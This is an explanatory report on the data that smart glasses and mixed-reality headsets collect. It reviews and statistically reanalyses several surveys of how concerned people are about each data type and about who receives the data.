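# Privacy concerns about the data that smart glasses and mixed-reality headsets collect

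## What smart glasses and mixed-reality headsets record

Smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but contain a camera, microphones and an AI assistant, and some models also have a display in the lens. A mixed-reality headset is bulkier, more like ski goggles, and must sense the user's real surroundings to place digital objects in them. Headsets and display glasses are forms of extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. Glasses without a display are not strictly XR, although Google's version runs on software called Android XR.

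Smart glasses and mixed-reality headsets collect data about both wearers and bystanders, meaning anyone nearby whose image, voice or behaviour the device can record. Wearers have chosen the device and accepted its terms, but bystanders have done neither and may not know that someone's glasses contain a camera. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera glasses, focuses on the tension between the two groups.

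In the early 2010s, Google and the eyewear maker Vuzix tried to fit a smartphone's functions into a light frame, but few people adopted the glasses. For some years afterwards, makers produced glasses that specialised in filming, showing information or playing sound, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*. Since about 2023, makers have added AI models that process images and speech together. This matters a good deal for privacy because the camera, which once recorded clips for its owner to watch, now supplies images to a system that interprets the scene.

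### Camera glasses, display glasses and headsets

Camera glasses have no screen. The wearer talks to the assistant and hears the answer through small speakers near the ears. The best-known example is the Ray-Ban Meta, on sale since September 2023. Google and Samsung's rival, the Intelligent Eyewear, goes on sale on 10 December 2026 in the United States and South Korea. *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026) gives a starting price of $395 and a weight of about 41 grams, lighter than Meta's glasses. Dezeen described this model as "audio-only", which can mislead because the term refers only to how the glasses deliver answers. The same report noted the model's front-facing camera. According to UploadVR, every pair on Google's platform will have a camera, microphones and speakers, and only the display is optional.

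Display glasses add a picture to the lens while leaving the view of the world clear. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, released in September 2025, shows the picture to one eye. Snap's Specs, from June 2026, and the RayNeo X3 Pro show it to both.

Mixed-reality headsets such as Samsung's Galaxy XR and Apple's Vision Pro cover the eyes completely. They film the room and show it, almost without delay, on screens in front of the wearer's eyes, with digital objects added. People mostly use them indoors and sitting down, so they film fewer strangers than camera glasses worn on a walk to work. The difference between headsets and glasses is shrinking, though. Wareable reported that Xreal's Project Aura, which Google announced for 2026, is a wired pair of glasses that runs the same full applications as the Galaxy XR.

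Few people own these devices yet. Security.org, a consumer review site, surveyed more than 1,000 American adults for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). About 5% said they owned smart glasses with a camera, which the site estimates to be 13.4 million people, and 71% were at least somewhat familiar with them. That 5% is only about fifty respondents, so sampling error alone allows a range of about 10 to 17 million. Even 10 million looks high, since Meta sold roughly seven million pairs in 2025, an estimated 82% of the market, according to The Next Web's *Google partners with Warby Parker and Gentle Monster for Gemini-powered smart glasses*. By comparison, 37% of American adults have a smartwatch, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people.

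### The data streams

The most obvious data comes from outward-facing cameras. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve models of smart glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026. The eleven with a published camera resolution have 8 to 16 megapixels, enough to recognise objects and record activities. Smart glasses use the camera on request, when the wearer takes a photo, records a video or asks the assistant a question. A headset that covers the eyes must keep its cameras running for as long as the wearer wants to see the room. It can process each frame and discard it, but the wearer cannot switch the cameras off and keep using the device normally. Both kinds of device capture more than the wearer intends. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, lists menus, street signs and the faces of strangers.

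A depth sensor makes the flat picture three-dimensional by measuring how far away each surface is. A magnetometer, which works like a compass, helps to work out which way things face. Software needs both to keep a virtual screen in place on a real wall. A device that doesn't place virtual objects has much less use for a map of the room. According to public specifications, only three of the twelve models have this kind of spatial awareness (the INMO Air3, the RayNeo X3 Pro and Snap's Specs), and all three have displays for both eyes.

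The same twelve models each have three to six microphones. A voice reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software can use these differences to favour sound from one direction, usually the wearer's mouth. The microphones can still pick up other people's voices.

Eye trackers use small inward-facing cameras, usually with infrared light that the wearer cannot see. Software computes where the person is looking from the position of the pupil. On the Vision Pro, the wearer selects a button by looking at it and pinching two fingers together. Meta's Quest 3, the Ray-Ban Meta and the Meta Ray-Ban Display do not have eye tracking. A gaze direction means little until software matches it to a scene, so an eye tracker on glasses also needs an outward-facing camera. *PrivacEye* (Steil, Koelle and colleagues, 2018) identifies this camera as a threat to the privacy of both wearers and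 bystanders.

An inertial measurement unit, a chip that registers acceleration and rotation, tracks head movement. Its readings are used to steady video, keep virtual objects in place when the head turns and detect nods. Devices track hand movement in different ways. Headsets film the hands with their outward-facing cameras. Gesture control on Samsung's glasses requires a Galaxy Watch 9, according to Notebookcheck's *Samsung Galaxy Glasses are official* (2026). The Meta Ray-Ban Display comes with a wristband that reads electrical signals from the forearm muscles.

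Smart glasses usually get the wearer's location from their paired phone, and they need it to give directions or find the nearest pharmacy.

The gap between expectations and current products is widest for body signals. Research on eyewear covers heart rate, skin temperature, and muscle and brain activity. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 papers, lists physiological signals among those that can be sensed from the face, along with sight, sound, gaze and head motion. Among products on sale today, heart rate and skin temperature readings generally come from a watch, and muscle activity readings from Meta's wristband. Measuring brain activity requires electrodes against the head, which neither the Ray-Ban Meta nor the Galaxy XR has. Survey questions about brain data from glasses are therefore mostly about a possible future product.

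The last stream comes from the software rather than a sensor. When someone pins a virtual calendar above a real desk, the software has to record the object, its position and often what the person did with it. This record is more like a browsing history than a recording, but it also contains part of the layout of a home.

The table compares data streams across device classes. Its figures for glasses come from a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, based on manufacturers' public materials. That comparison does not cover eye tracking, location or body signals, so the entries for those apply to the products named above.

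| Data stream | What produces it | Why the device needs it | Camera glasses | Display glasses | Mixed-reality headsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Outward cameras | Photos, video, questions about the scene; in headsets, the wearer's own view | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Yes, throughout use |
| Depth and room shape | Depth and distance sensors, magnetometer | Fixing digital objects in place, navigation | None disclosed | Some models | Yes |
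| Sound | Microphones | Voice commands, calls, translation | Yes, 3 to 6 microphones | Yes, 3 to 6 microphones | Yes |
| Eye movement | Inward cameras | Selecting by gaze | Not on Ray-Ban Meta | Not on Meta Ray-Ban Display | Galaxy XR and Vision Pro, not Quest 3 |
| Head motion | Inertial measurement unit | Steady images, head gestures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand motion | Outward cameras, watch or wristband | Control without touch | Samsung's glasses, through a watch | Meta Ray-Ban Display, through a wristband | Yes, through cameras |
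| Location | Paired phone or nearby networks | Directions, local answers | Through the phone | Usually through the phone | Approximate, usually from Wi-Fi |
| Body signals | Optical and heat sensors, electrodes | Fitness features, muscle control | Through a paired watch | Muscle signals through Meta's wristband | Not built into Galaxy XR or Vision Pro |
| Virtual objects | Software | Keeping objects where the user left them | No | Yes | Yes |

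### One request, from the frame to the cloud

A wearer of the new Google glasses can look at a whiteboard in a meeting and ask Gemini, Google's assistant, to turn it into notes. This is one of the features that Samsung presented in July, according to Quartz (2026).

To detect a wake word, smart glasses must keep some hardware running before the wearer speaks. In several recent designs, such as the Xiaomi AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4, a very low-power chip monitors the microphones while the main processor sleeps. Pogorelec reports that directional microphones on Google's glasses focus on the wearer's voice by default, and that the camera then supplies an image of the scene. The image may include bystanders, and Google designed the glasses to redact their faces before Gemini processes it.

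The glasses encrypt the data and send it to the phone or the cloud. They need a connected smartphone to work, and Keverenge (2026) reported in *Samsung’s first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window* that they rely on it for the heavier AI processing. Large models that handle images and speech still need more computing power than wearable chips can offer, and phones have limits too, so assistants tend to do light work locally and send harder reasoning to a data centre. Eleven of the twelve devices that Yuan and colleagues compared come with a named cloud AI service.

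Encryption in transit protects the request from anyone who intercepts it, but the company that answers it can still read it, because a model needs the picture in readable form to say what is on the whiteboard. Google has a hardened environment for this kind of processing, Private AI Compute, but it is not yet available for the glasses. For now, the protection once a request reaches Google consists mainly of rules about use. Google keeps the camera images out of the user's Gemini History, AI training and ad targeting. Pogorelec mentions no such rule for the wearer's spoken words.

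The assistant often does more than answer a request, such as saving notes to a file. Popular Science's *Google's Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one spoken command led the assistant to queue a coffee order with the delivery service DoorDash on the wearer's phone, and the wearer only had to tap to confirm it. Such a request involves another company, which keeps its own records. Some features can't work without storing data. Fortune (2025), for example, quotes Google's promise that the glasses will help wearers "remember what's important".

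Data from a single question can end up in the glasses, on the phone, on the assistant company's servers and with whichever service carries out the task. Among the glasses that Yuan and colleagues compare, those with published figures have 32 to 128 gigabytes of storage. An ordinary photo or video goes to the wearer's gallery instead, and the recording light comes on. The face redaction that Pogorelec describes applies only to questions put to Gemini, not to these recordings. Pogorelec also cautions that the redaction and the voice focus are so far design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Buyers can first test them on 10 December.

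### Measured data and inferred data

Much of what people fear from these devices involves information that no sensor measures directly. Extraction means obtaining a data type from the device, whether a sensor measures it directly or software computes it from other signals. Location, for example, can be extracted from a phone's satellite receiver or from a photograph with a legible street sign. Inference goes further and derives a personal attribute that no sensor measures, such as identity, health or stress. Software can extract a voiceprint, a pattern that can identify the speaker, from a microphone recording, but concluding that the speaker is a particular named person or sounds unwell is inference.

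Inferences from recorded data can be wrong in a way that measurements usually are not, and a company that never had access to the device can make them long after the recording. They also fall outside the privacy controls that people know best. A permission screen can cover use of the microphone, but it is much harder to write one that covers every conclusion somebody may later draw from the sound. The accuracy of these inferences varies a lot between data streams.

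Research on which data flows people should object to often draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, sending a wearer's heart rate to their doctor may be acceptable, while sending it to their employer is a violation.

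## Which of twelve data types worry people most: a survey of 1,036 people

In December 2025, Efe Bozkir and Enkelejda Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich released a survey in which 1,036 people in Germany ranked twelve data types from most to least concerning. Location came first and body temperature last. Most of the order is solid, but some of the published significance tests do not fit the averages printed beside them. The ranking also doesn't show how worried people were about any of the data types.

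The paper is a preprint, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. The Technical University of Munich listed none among the publications of Kasneci's group in April 2026, and none had appeared on the group's news page by August.

### Who took part and what they imagined

Bozkir and Kasneci recruited adults living in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants earned about €2.75 for a survey that took about 11 minutes. Almost all of them had already used generative AI, but only a handful owned an XR device. Bozkir and Kasneci caution that the group is more comfortable with technology than the general public.

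Each participant first read a short text asking them to imagine owning glasses that sense the surroundings and the wearer's state, run apps like a phone, and include a voice assistant. Some of the wording came from *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, an earlier survey of Americans and Germans by Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025).

The text came in twelve versions, because Bozkir and Kasneci varied three things at once:

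- The glasses were either mixed-reality glasses or virtual-reality glasses, which replace the real view entirely.
- The assistant either understood specific voice commands or was a chatbot running on generative AI, with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as examples.
- The processing of speech took place on the glasses, on the participant's own server, or in the cloud of the company that provides the assistant.

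This is a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Each person saw only one version, so an even split would put about 86 people in each of the twelve groups and about 345 in each of the three processing conditions.

After reading the text, participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one on their willingness to use the glasses and one on their concerns. They then dragged twelve boxes, one for each data type, into order from most concerning (1) to least concerning (12). The boxes started in a random order, so people's tendency to leave items near where they find them would not consistently favor any data type. Participants also answered a question about which of the twelve types the glasses could extract.

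The boxes had labels such as "Text" or "Movements" without definitions, so participants had to decide for themselves whether "Text" meant messages, words shown in the lens or a transcript of what they had said to the assistant. The question also didn't specify who would receive the data or for what purpose. In terms of contextual integrity, it specified only the type of information, and participants had to fill in the rest. Because all participants imagined being the owner, the ranking covers only the wearer's concerns.

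### The ranking

The table gives the mean concern rank for each of the twelve data types, which is the average position people gave it. A lower number means more concern. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lay from that average. The last column compares each data type with audio, which Bozkir and Kasneci chose as their reference point because people mainly communicate with the assistant by voice.

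| Data type | Mean concern rank | Standard deviation | Published comparison with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 4.34 | 3.09 | More concerning (p < 0.01) |
| Video | 4.50 | 3.25 | No significant difference |
| Audio | 4.94 | 2.96 | Reference |
| Images | 5.35 | 3.07 | No significant difference |
| Eye tracking | 5.67 | 2.87 | No significant difference |
| Brain waves | 5.84 | 3.86 | No significant difference |
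| Movements | 6.55 | 2.71 | Less concerning (p < 0.01) |
| Text | 7.33 | 3.01 | Less concerning (p < 0.0001) |
| Heart rate | 7.86 | 3.01 | Less concerning (p < 0.0001) |
| Reaction times | 7.94 | 2.97 | Less concerning (p < 0.0001) |
| Virtual objects' states | 8.63 | 3.06 | Less concerning (p < 0.0001) |
| Body temperature | 9.05 | 2.95 | Less concerning (p < 0.0001) |

The four data types that worried people most cover the wearer's location and what the cameras and microphones pick up. All four are familiar from phones. The record of virtual objects, the only type that hardly exists outside XR, ranked second to last.

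### How to read a mean rank

Each person ranked the twelve data types from 1 to 12, so the positions on every list add up to 78, as do the twelve means. One type can therefore move up only if others move down. If a scandal about location tracking led everyone to rank location first, its mean would fall from 4.34 to 1, and the means of the other eleven types would rise by a combined 3.34, even if nobody had become less worried about them.

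If people ordered the list at random, every type would average 6.5. Movements averaged 6.55, almost exactly the same. How far a type falls from 6.5 also depends on what else is on the list. Video and images are separate items, though many people would see them as one worry about the camera. If they were combined, every type that people now rank below both would move up a position. Adding "faces of people nearby" or "contacts" to the list would also have changed the averages.

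With 1,036 people, chance affects these average ranks very little. The standard error, which measures how much a mean would vary between samples of this size, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For location, that is 3.09 / 32.2, or about 0.1 of a rank. For the difference between two data types, it is about 0.13 to 0.15.

By that standard, three neighbouring pairs in the table are ties: eye tracking and brain waves (0.17 apart), heart rate and reaction times (0.08), and the top two, location and video (0.16). Bozkir and Kasneci name location as the most concerning type, and it does have the lowest mean, but they tested each type only against audio, so they never compared location with video. Based on the published figures, the gap between those two is a little over one standard error, which could easily be chance. It would be significant only if people's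 rankings of location and video were strongly correlated, at about 0.66, so it is safer to call the two joint first.

The average ranks describe the group well, but they predict an individual's top worry poorly because people's rankings varied widely. Although the standard errors are small, the standard deviation is about 3, which is large for a twelve-place list. The published means imply a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of about 0.20, on a scale from 0 when rankings have nothing in common to 1 when everyone gives the same order. If the differences between ranks follow roughly a bell curve and the ranks are uncorrelated, about 86% of participants placed location above body temperature, but only about 56% placed it above audio.

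### The split over brain waves

Brain waves have the largest standard deviation in the table, 3.86. If people had spread brain waves evenly over all twelve positions, the standard deviation would have been 3.45. The higher figure means that many people put brain waves near the top, many put them near the bottom, and relatively few put them in the middle.

If, for example, 42% of participants placed brain waves in the top three positions, 34% in the bottom four and the remaining 24% in between, the mean would be 5.85 and the standard deviation 3.84, almost the published values. These percentages are invented, and other distributions would fit too. The published mean of 5.84 is a poor summary, because the fewest people seem to have put brain waves in the middle of the list.

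The 3.86 is unlikely to be a misprint. When everyone ranks all twelve items, the variance of the ranks (the square of the standard deviation) is 143/12, or 11.92. This equals the average of the twelve items' variances plus the variance of their means. The published figures give 9.48 and 2.43 for these, which add up to 11.92 within rounding.

Participants most likely split because they disagreed about whether glasses can read brain activity, since they also divided on that when asked what can be extracted. Someone who believes it possible has good reason to rank it first, while someone who thinks it absurd can rank it last. This is a guess, because Bozkir and Kasneci report the two answers separately, but their data could be used to check it directly.

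### The comparison of audio with brain waves

Bozkir and Kasneci report that audio, video, images, eye tracking and brain waves raised comparable concern. This is surprising for brain waves, which are 0.90 of a rank away from audio. If the two ranks are uncorrelated, the standard error of that gap is about 0.15. The gap is therefore about six standard errors, and two are normally enough for statistical significance.

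A correlation between the two ranks would change the standard error, but not enough to make the difference look like chance. With these means and standard deviations, the standard error can be at most 0.21, which would happen if everyone who ranks audio high ranks brain waves correspondingly low. The difference is more than four times that, and correcting for eleven comparisons would not make it look like chance either.

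The statistical model probably explains this. Bozkir and Kasneci used a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression for data in which each person gives several answers. It included the data type, the three varied factors and a personal baseline for each participant. Because everyone's twelve ranks average exactly 6.5, the baseline adds nothing, and a factor such as mixed versus virtual reality cannot raise or lower a group's average rank. It can only change the order, for example by making video more worrying in one group than in another. Detecting such a change in a regression requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another. The paper's description does not mention interaction terms for this model, but the three factors would be useless in it without them.

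Adding an interaction term to a regression changes what the other coefficients mean. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), a statistics tutorial, shows this with simulated data on two factors, A and B, with two levels each. The group averages are 10 and 20 at the first level of A and 10 and 40 at the second, so the overall average rises from 15 to 25. A conventional analysis of variance finds a significant effect of A (p = 0.040). A regression with the software's default settings, known as treatment coding, estimates the effect of A as exactly zero, because the coefficient compares only the two groups at the reference level of B, which both average 10.

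If the same settings were applied to the survey, the line for "brain waves" would compare audio with brain waves within a single reference group, such as the people who read about mixed reality, voice commands and on-device processing. That group would have about 86 people instead of 1,036, and the standard error would be about three and a half times as large.

The next table tests this idea by dividing each gap by its standard error, first for the whole sample and then for a group of 86. The standard errors use the average variance from the published figures. A ratio of about 2 corresponds to p = 0.05, 2.6 to p = 0.01 and 3.9 to p = 0.0001.

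| Data type | Gap to audio, in ranks | Ratio, all 1,036 people | Ratio, one group of 86 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.60 higher | 4.4 | 1.3 | p < 0.01 |
| Video | 0.44 higher | 3.3 | 0.9 | Not significant |
| Images | 0.41 lower | 3.0 | 0.9 | Not significant |
| Eye tracking | 0.73 lower | 5.4 | 1.6 | Not significant |
| Brain waves | 0.90 lower | 6.7 | 1.9 | Not significant |
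| Movements | 1.61 lower | 11.9 | 3.4 | p < 0.01 |
| Text | 2.39 lower | 17.7 | 5.1 | p < 0.0001 |

If the tests had used the whole sample, every comparison should have been significant. The single-group column matches the published results in every row except location. For location to reach p < 0.01 in a group of 86, the gap in that group would have to be about 1.2 ranks, twice the gap in the whole sample. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one group in ten.

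This explanation is a reconstruction that only the model's full output could confirm, but it fits much better than the alternative, in which a difference of nearly twelve standard errors for movements was reported with a p-value of only "less than 0.01". If it is right, the means in the first table are sound and the published tests understate the differences between them. Participants as a group were less concerned about eye tracking and brain waves than about audio, and probably a little less concerned about still images too. The standard remedy is to recode the factors so that each coefficient averages over all twelve groups, which the tutorial calls sum contrasts.

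### Why medical data ranked low

Bozkir and Kasneci had expected unusual and medical data, such as brain waves, body temperature and heart rate, to cause the most concern. Heart rate ranked ninth of the twelve types and body temperature last. They call the result "somewhat unforeseen" and leave the reasons to further research.

Part of the answer may be that the question mixes two judgements: how bad it would be if a data type got out, and how likely the glasses are to collect it. Consumer devices now collect location, video, audio and images, whereas current glasses measure hardly any body signals themselves. Someone who considers medical data highly sensitive could still rank it low because the threat seems remote. The survey text may have encouraged this, since it mentioned recording where people look and what they say but covered the body only with the vague phrase "your own state".

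The text did not mention location either, yet location came first, so prompting cannot fully explain the ranking. Location is also the type of data to which glasses add the least, since the paired phone already has it. Bozkir and Kasneci make much the same observation and find the result odd. It makes more sense if people ranked the data by what they imagine someone could do with it, because a stranger could use their location to find them, but few people could say what a stranger would do with their temperature.

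Text's low ranking is harder to justify on those grounds. A transcript of a conversation with the assistant contains most of what makes the recording sensitive, apart from the sound of the voice, but text ranked 2.39 places below audio. Many participants were probably thinking of some other kind of text.

Other surveys, which put different questions to different people, order the data types differently, and medical data often does worse in them.

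### How worried people were overall

A ranking shows only relative concern, because someone untroubled by all twelve data types could rank them the same way as someone alarmed by all twelve. Judging the level of concern also requires the questionnaire scores.

The concern scores come from the Mixed Reality Concerns questionnaire. Katins, Woźniak and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Assessing User Apprehensions About Mixed Reality Artifacts and Applications* by cutting 120 draft statements down to nine. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each group of three statements gives one score. The security and privacy statements express worry that outsiders will get into the system, that sensitive data will reach unauthorised parties and that personal information will be misused. The trust statements instead express confidence that only legitimate people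 have access, that the system is secure and that it protects the user's anonymity.

On average, participants in the German survey were moderately worried about security and privacy (about 3.7, where 3 is neutral) and slightly distrustful (about 2.7 for trust). The standard deviation for security and privacy was about 1, so many participants were at or below neutral on that measure.

For comparison, Katins and colleagues showed 100 people in the United Kingdom and the United States one of two versions of an augmented-reality guide for tourists. The plain version scored 9.86 out of 15 for security and privacy, or 3.3 per statement. The second version could also hide parts of the real view, a feature the researchers chose because they expected it to worry people, and it scored 11.7, or 3.9 per statement. Bozkir and Kasneci's 3.7 is between the two, closer to the second version. The trust scores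 of the tourist guides, converted to the same direction, were about 2.8 and 2.7, so the German participants were about as distrustful as the people who saw the second version. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different countries and only the tourist guides came with a picture.

### Device, own server or cloud made no detectable difference

None of the three factors that Bozkir and Kasneci varied had a detectable effect on any score for concern or willingness to use the glasses. The table shows the concern scores under each condition. "Social implications" covers fears of losing the distinction between virtual and real behaviour, of harmful influence on one's own behaviour, and of seeming cut off from other people.

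| Condition | Security and privacy | Social implications | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reality | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.67 |
| Virtual reality | 3.67 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Voice commands | 3.68 | 3.42 | 2.65 |
| Generative AI | 3.70 | 3.49 | 2.66 |
| Processing on the device | 3.64 | 3.47 | 2.67 |
| Processing on own server | 3.67 | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Processing in the provider's cloud | 3.76 | 3.48 | 2.61 |

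The place of processing matters most for privacy design, since companies often advertise on-device processing as a protection. Security and privacy concern rose in the expected order, from 3.64 on the device to 3.76 in the cloud, but the difference of 0.12 is small. With about 345 people in each condition, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.27. This rules out a big effect of this one sentence on this one score, but not a modest one.

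This is in tension with other research. Bemmann, of LMU Munich, and co-authors write that privacy concerns about apps that use phone sensors grow especially when the data leaves the user's device. Bozkir and Kasneci had also expected cloud processing to put people off. They suggest that popular chatbots have got people used to it, or that people have resigned themselves to losing control of their data. They also point to the earlier survey by Bozkir and colleagues, in which concern rose when other people could access the data and depended much less on which computer held it.

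The survey's wording offers a simpler explanation. The sentence about processing covered only the speech interaction, so participants were not told where the camera images or eye-tracking data would go. But the scores concern the whole system. Two of the three security and privacy statements are about unauthorised outsiders, which would not include a cloud provider the user has signed up with. Only the third, on misuse, could capture worry about the provider. People could therefore be quite worried about cloud processing and still give much the same answers.

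Each participant also saw only one version, so someone who read that speech goes to the provider's cloud had little reason to see this as the bad option. Showing each person all three arrangements side by side would probably produce a larger effect, though it would also prompt people to look for a difference.

Similar doubts apply to the other two null results. The virtual-reality text described the glasses as able to perceive their surroundings, just as the mixed-reality text did, before mentioning that they record virtual scenes. This blurs the main privacy difference between the two. Bozkir and Kasneci add that the talking assistant may have drawn people's attention in both cases. For the comparison between voice commands and generative AI, they suspect that participants who read about simple commands assumed a chatbot was behind them, because nearly all participants already used chatbots.

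The twelve mean ranks pool all respondents, roughly half of whom were imagining a virtual-reality headset. Video might rank higher in a survey about camera glasses worn in the street.

### Gender, ownership and AI use

Participants' personal characteristics mattered more than the scenario they read. Men were significantly less concerned than women about security and privacy and about social implications (p < 0.0001 for both). Men were also more willing to use the glasses on all seven measures of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology 2 questionnaire: expected usefulness, ease of use, other people's opinions, practical support, enjoyment, habit and intention to use.

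People who had owned XR glasses were less accepting than other participants on all of those measures except usefulness. Bozkir and Kasneci suggest that the novelty may have worn off, or that owners may know better what the devices can do. The result comes from only a handful of owners. Participants were asked whether they had ever owned XR glasses, so the result may also reflect the kind of people who buy an early headset and give up on it.

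People who used generative AI for more hours a day tended to show greater acceptance on five of the seven measures and somewhat more trust (p < 0.05). But people who had ever used it were more concerned about security, privacy and social implications than people who never had. Bozkir and Kasneci acknowledge that this second finding is weak because so few participants had never used generative AI.

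From these patterns they recommend public education and training, on the theory that familiarity leads to acceptance. The evidence for that theory is thin. People who trust AI services are likely to use them more, so trust could lead to use rather than the other way around. The owners, who had the most direct experience of the glasses, were the less accepting group.

Participants expected the glasses to be fun (about 4.0 out of 5) and easy to use (about 3.8), but were moderately worried about privacy. Their intention to use the glasses was only about 2.8, slightly below neutral. Bozkir and Kasneci describe the technology as accepted, which is fair for expected enjoyment and ease of use but somewhat overstates participants' intention to use it.

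## Why other studies rank the data types differently

*Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) found that location was the most concerning of twelve data types. *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection* (Gallardo, Choy and colleagues, 2023) found that interviewees accepted the collection of location data most easily. Both results can be right, because people in the two studies probably had different recipients in mind. A 2014 survey supports this explanation. About a quarter of its answers were "very upset" when an app sent someone's location only to its own server, compared with more than four in five when the app made the location public.

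### How upset 1,782 Americans said they would be

Lee, Lee and colleagues surveyed American internet users in August 2014 for *Information Disclosure Concerns in The Age of Wearable Computing* (2016). They recruited 2,250 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 1,782 after removing those who failed a comprehension check, left answers blank or were under 18. Most (83%) owned no wearable device.

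Lee and colleagues asked participants to imagine owning the "Cubetastic3000", a computer worn on the head all day. It could capture video, photos, audio and body signals such as heart rate, and it ran apps from an app store. The researchers invented the device because they feared that news stories about Google Glass would influence the answers.

In every question, Lee and colleagues asked participants how they would feel if an app on the device learned something about them and shared it with someone without asking first. They combined 72 kinds of data with four recipients (friends, work contacts, the public and the app's own server) to make 288 scenarios, and gave each participant six at random. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset). The main measure is the very-upset rate, the share of answers at 5. Lee and colleagues preferred it to an average because the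 steps on the scale may not be equal, and because almost anyone would be a little annoyed by an app that acts without permission.

The wearer's bank details and a video of the wearer unclothed both scored 96%, and a photo of the wearer at home scored 88%. Eye patterns (41%) and heart rate (28%) scored much lower, and language and gender were last at about 15%.

Location ranked in the middle of the 72 types, at 61% for tracking to within metres (47th) and 63% for tracking to within centimetres (43rd). Scores for audio depended on what the microphone recorded: 86% for conversations at work, 85% for phone calls, 78% for conversations in general, 60% for the sounds around the wearer and 54% for sounds the device itself makes, such as notifications. About 140 people rated each type, so each score has a margin of error of up to about eight points. Location and surrounding sound are therefore statistically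 tied. The gap of about 16 points between location and conversations in general is roughly three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

Scores vary in the same way wherever the list includes several items from one sensor. A photo of random strangers scored 61%, while a photo of the wearer unclothed scored 93%. Health data varied even more, with heart rate at 28%, sleeping patterns at 40%, medication at 69% and medical conditions at 77%. A diagnosis upsets people far more than a measurement that someone might use to infer it. This helps explain why heart rate and body temperature ranked near the bottom in the German survey. Both are sensor readings, and Bozkir and Kasneci did not include a diagnosis on their list.

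Lee and colleagues also averaged the data types by category. Video (78%) and photos (76%) ranked highest, followed by audio (67%), demographic data (65%), behaviour (53%) and biometric data (46%). The demographic figure is high because they put bank details and social security numbers in that category. They had not expected people to find biometric data so harmless, and suspected that most people knew little about what a thief could do with it.

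### Who receives the data

Participants were much less upset when the data went only to the app's server (42%) than when it went to friends (69%), the public (72%) or work contacts (75%). Lee and colleagues suggest that data on a server has fewer social consequences, and that devices normally collect some facts that would be odd for a person to know. For example, a fitness band has to record when its owner sleeps, but the owner's friends don't need to know.

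The table gives the very-upset rate by recipient for a selection of types.

| Data type | Friends | Public | Work contacts | App's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 types | 69% | 72% | 75% | 42% |
| Recorded conversations | 86% | 85% | 87% | 55% |
| Medical conditions | 92% | 85% | 85% | 40% |
| Location to within metres | 57% | 92% | 63% | 25% |
| Location to within centimetres | 73% | 76% | 78% | 30% |
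| Eye patterns | 48% | 50% | 61% | 6% |
| Heart rate | 21% | 36% | 44% | 9% |

Only about 35 people rated each combination, so individual percentages are noisy. For example, people rated publishing someone's position to within metres as worse (92%) than publishing it to within centimetres (76%), even though the metre-level position reveals less. Averaging the two location rows gives steadier figures of 84% for the public and 28% for the app's server.

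Lee and colleagues call the effect of the recipient small because they report a phi, a measure of effect size, of 0.11 for work contacts compared with the app's server. They seem to have left out the last step of the calculation. Phi is found by dividing the chi-square statistic by the number of answers and then taking the square root. Their chi-square of 565.9 and 5,083 answers give 0.111 before the square root and 0.33 after it. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one. A gap of 33 percentage points is also hard to call small.

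The kind of data still predicted answers better than the recipient did. Lee and colleagues compared regression models using the QIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, so lower is better. A model with no predictors scored 13,209. Adding the recipient lowered the score to 12,459, and adding the data type instead lowered it to 11,383. But the comparison depends on the list of data types. Its 72 items ranged from naked video to gender, so the data type was bound to explain a lot.

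People who scored higher on a standard internet privacy questionnaire tended to be very upset more often (a correlation of 0.45). Owning a wearable made no statistically significant difference after Lee and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

### What 21 users of augmented reality accepted and why

Gallardo and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who already used augmented reality (AR), the part of XR that adds digital content to the real view. They recruited 20 of them through Reddit, including 13 from forums for mobile games such as Pokémon GO and Ingress, which track players' locations as they walk to real places. Meta paid for part of the research.

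Participants imagined more advanced AR glasses and said how they would feel about the glasses collecting each of 15 data types. Efe Bozkir worked on both this study and the German survey, and every data type in the German survey except text has a counterpart among the 15. The interviews also covered face images, facial expressions, maps of indoor spaces, and voiceprints of both the wearer and other people.

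Gallardo and colleagues kept the word "privacy" out of their questions. When someone clearly accepted or rejected a data type, the interviewer gave a prepared example of a harm or benefit that went against the person's view. Only four answers changed across all the interviews. The researchers then labelled each answer comfortable, mixed or uncomfortable. A "comfortable" answer could include some hesitation, up to about a third of the answer.

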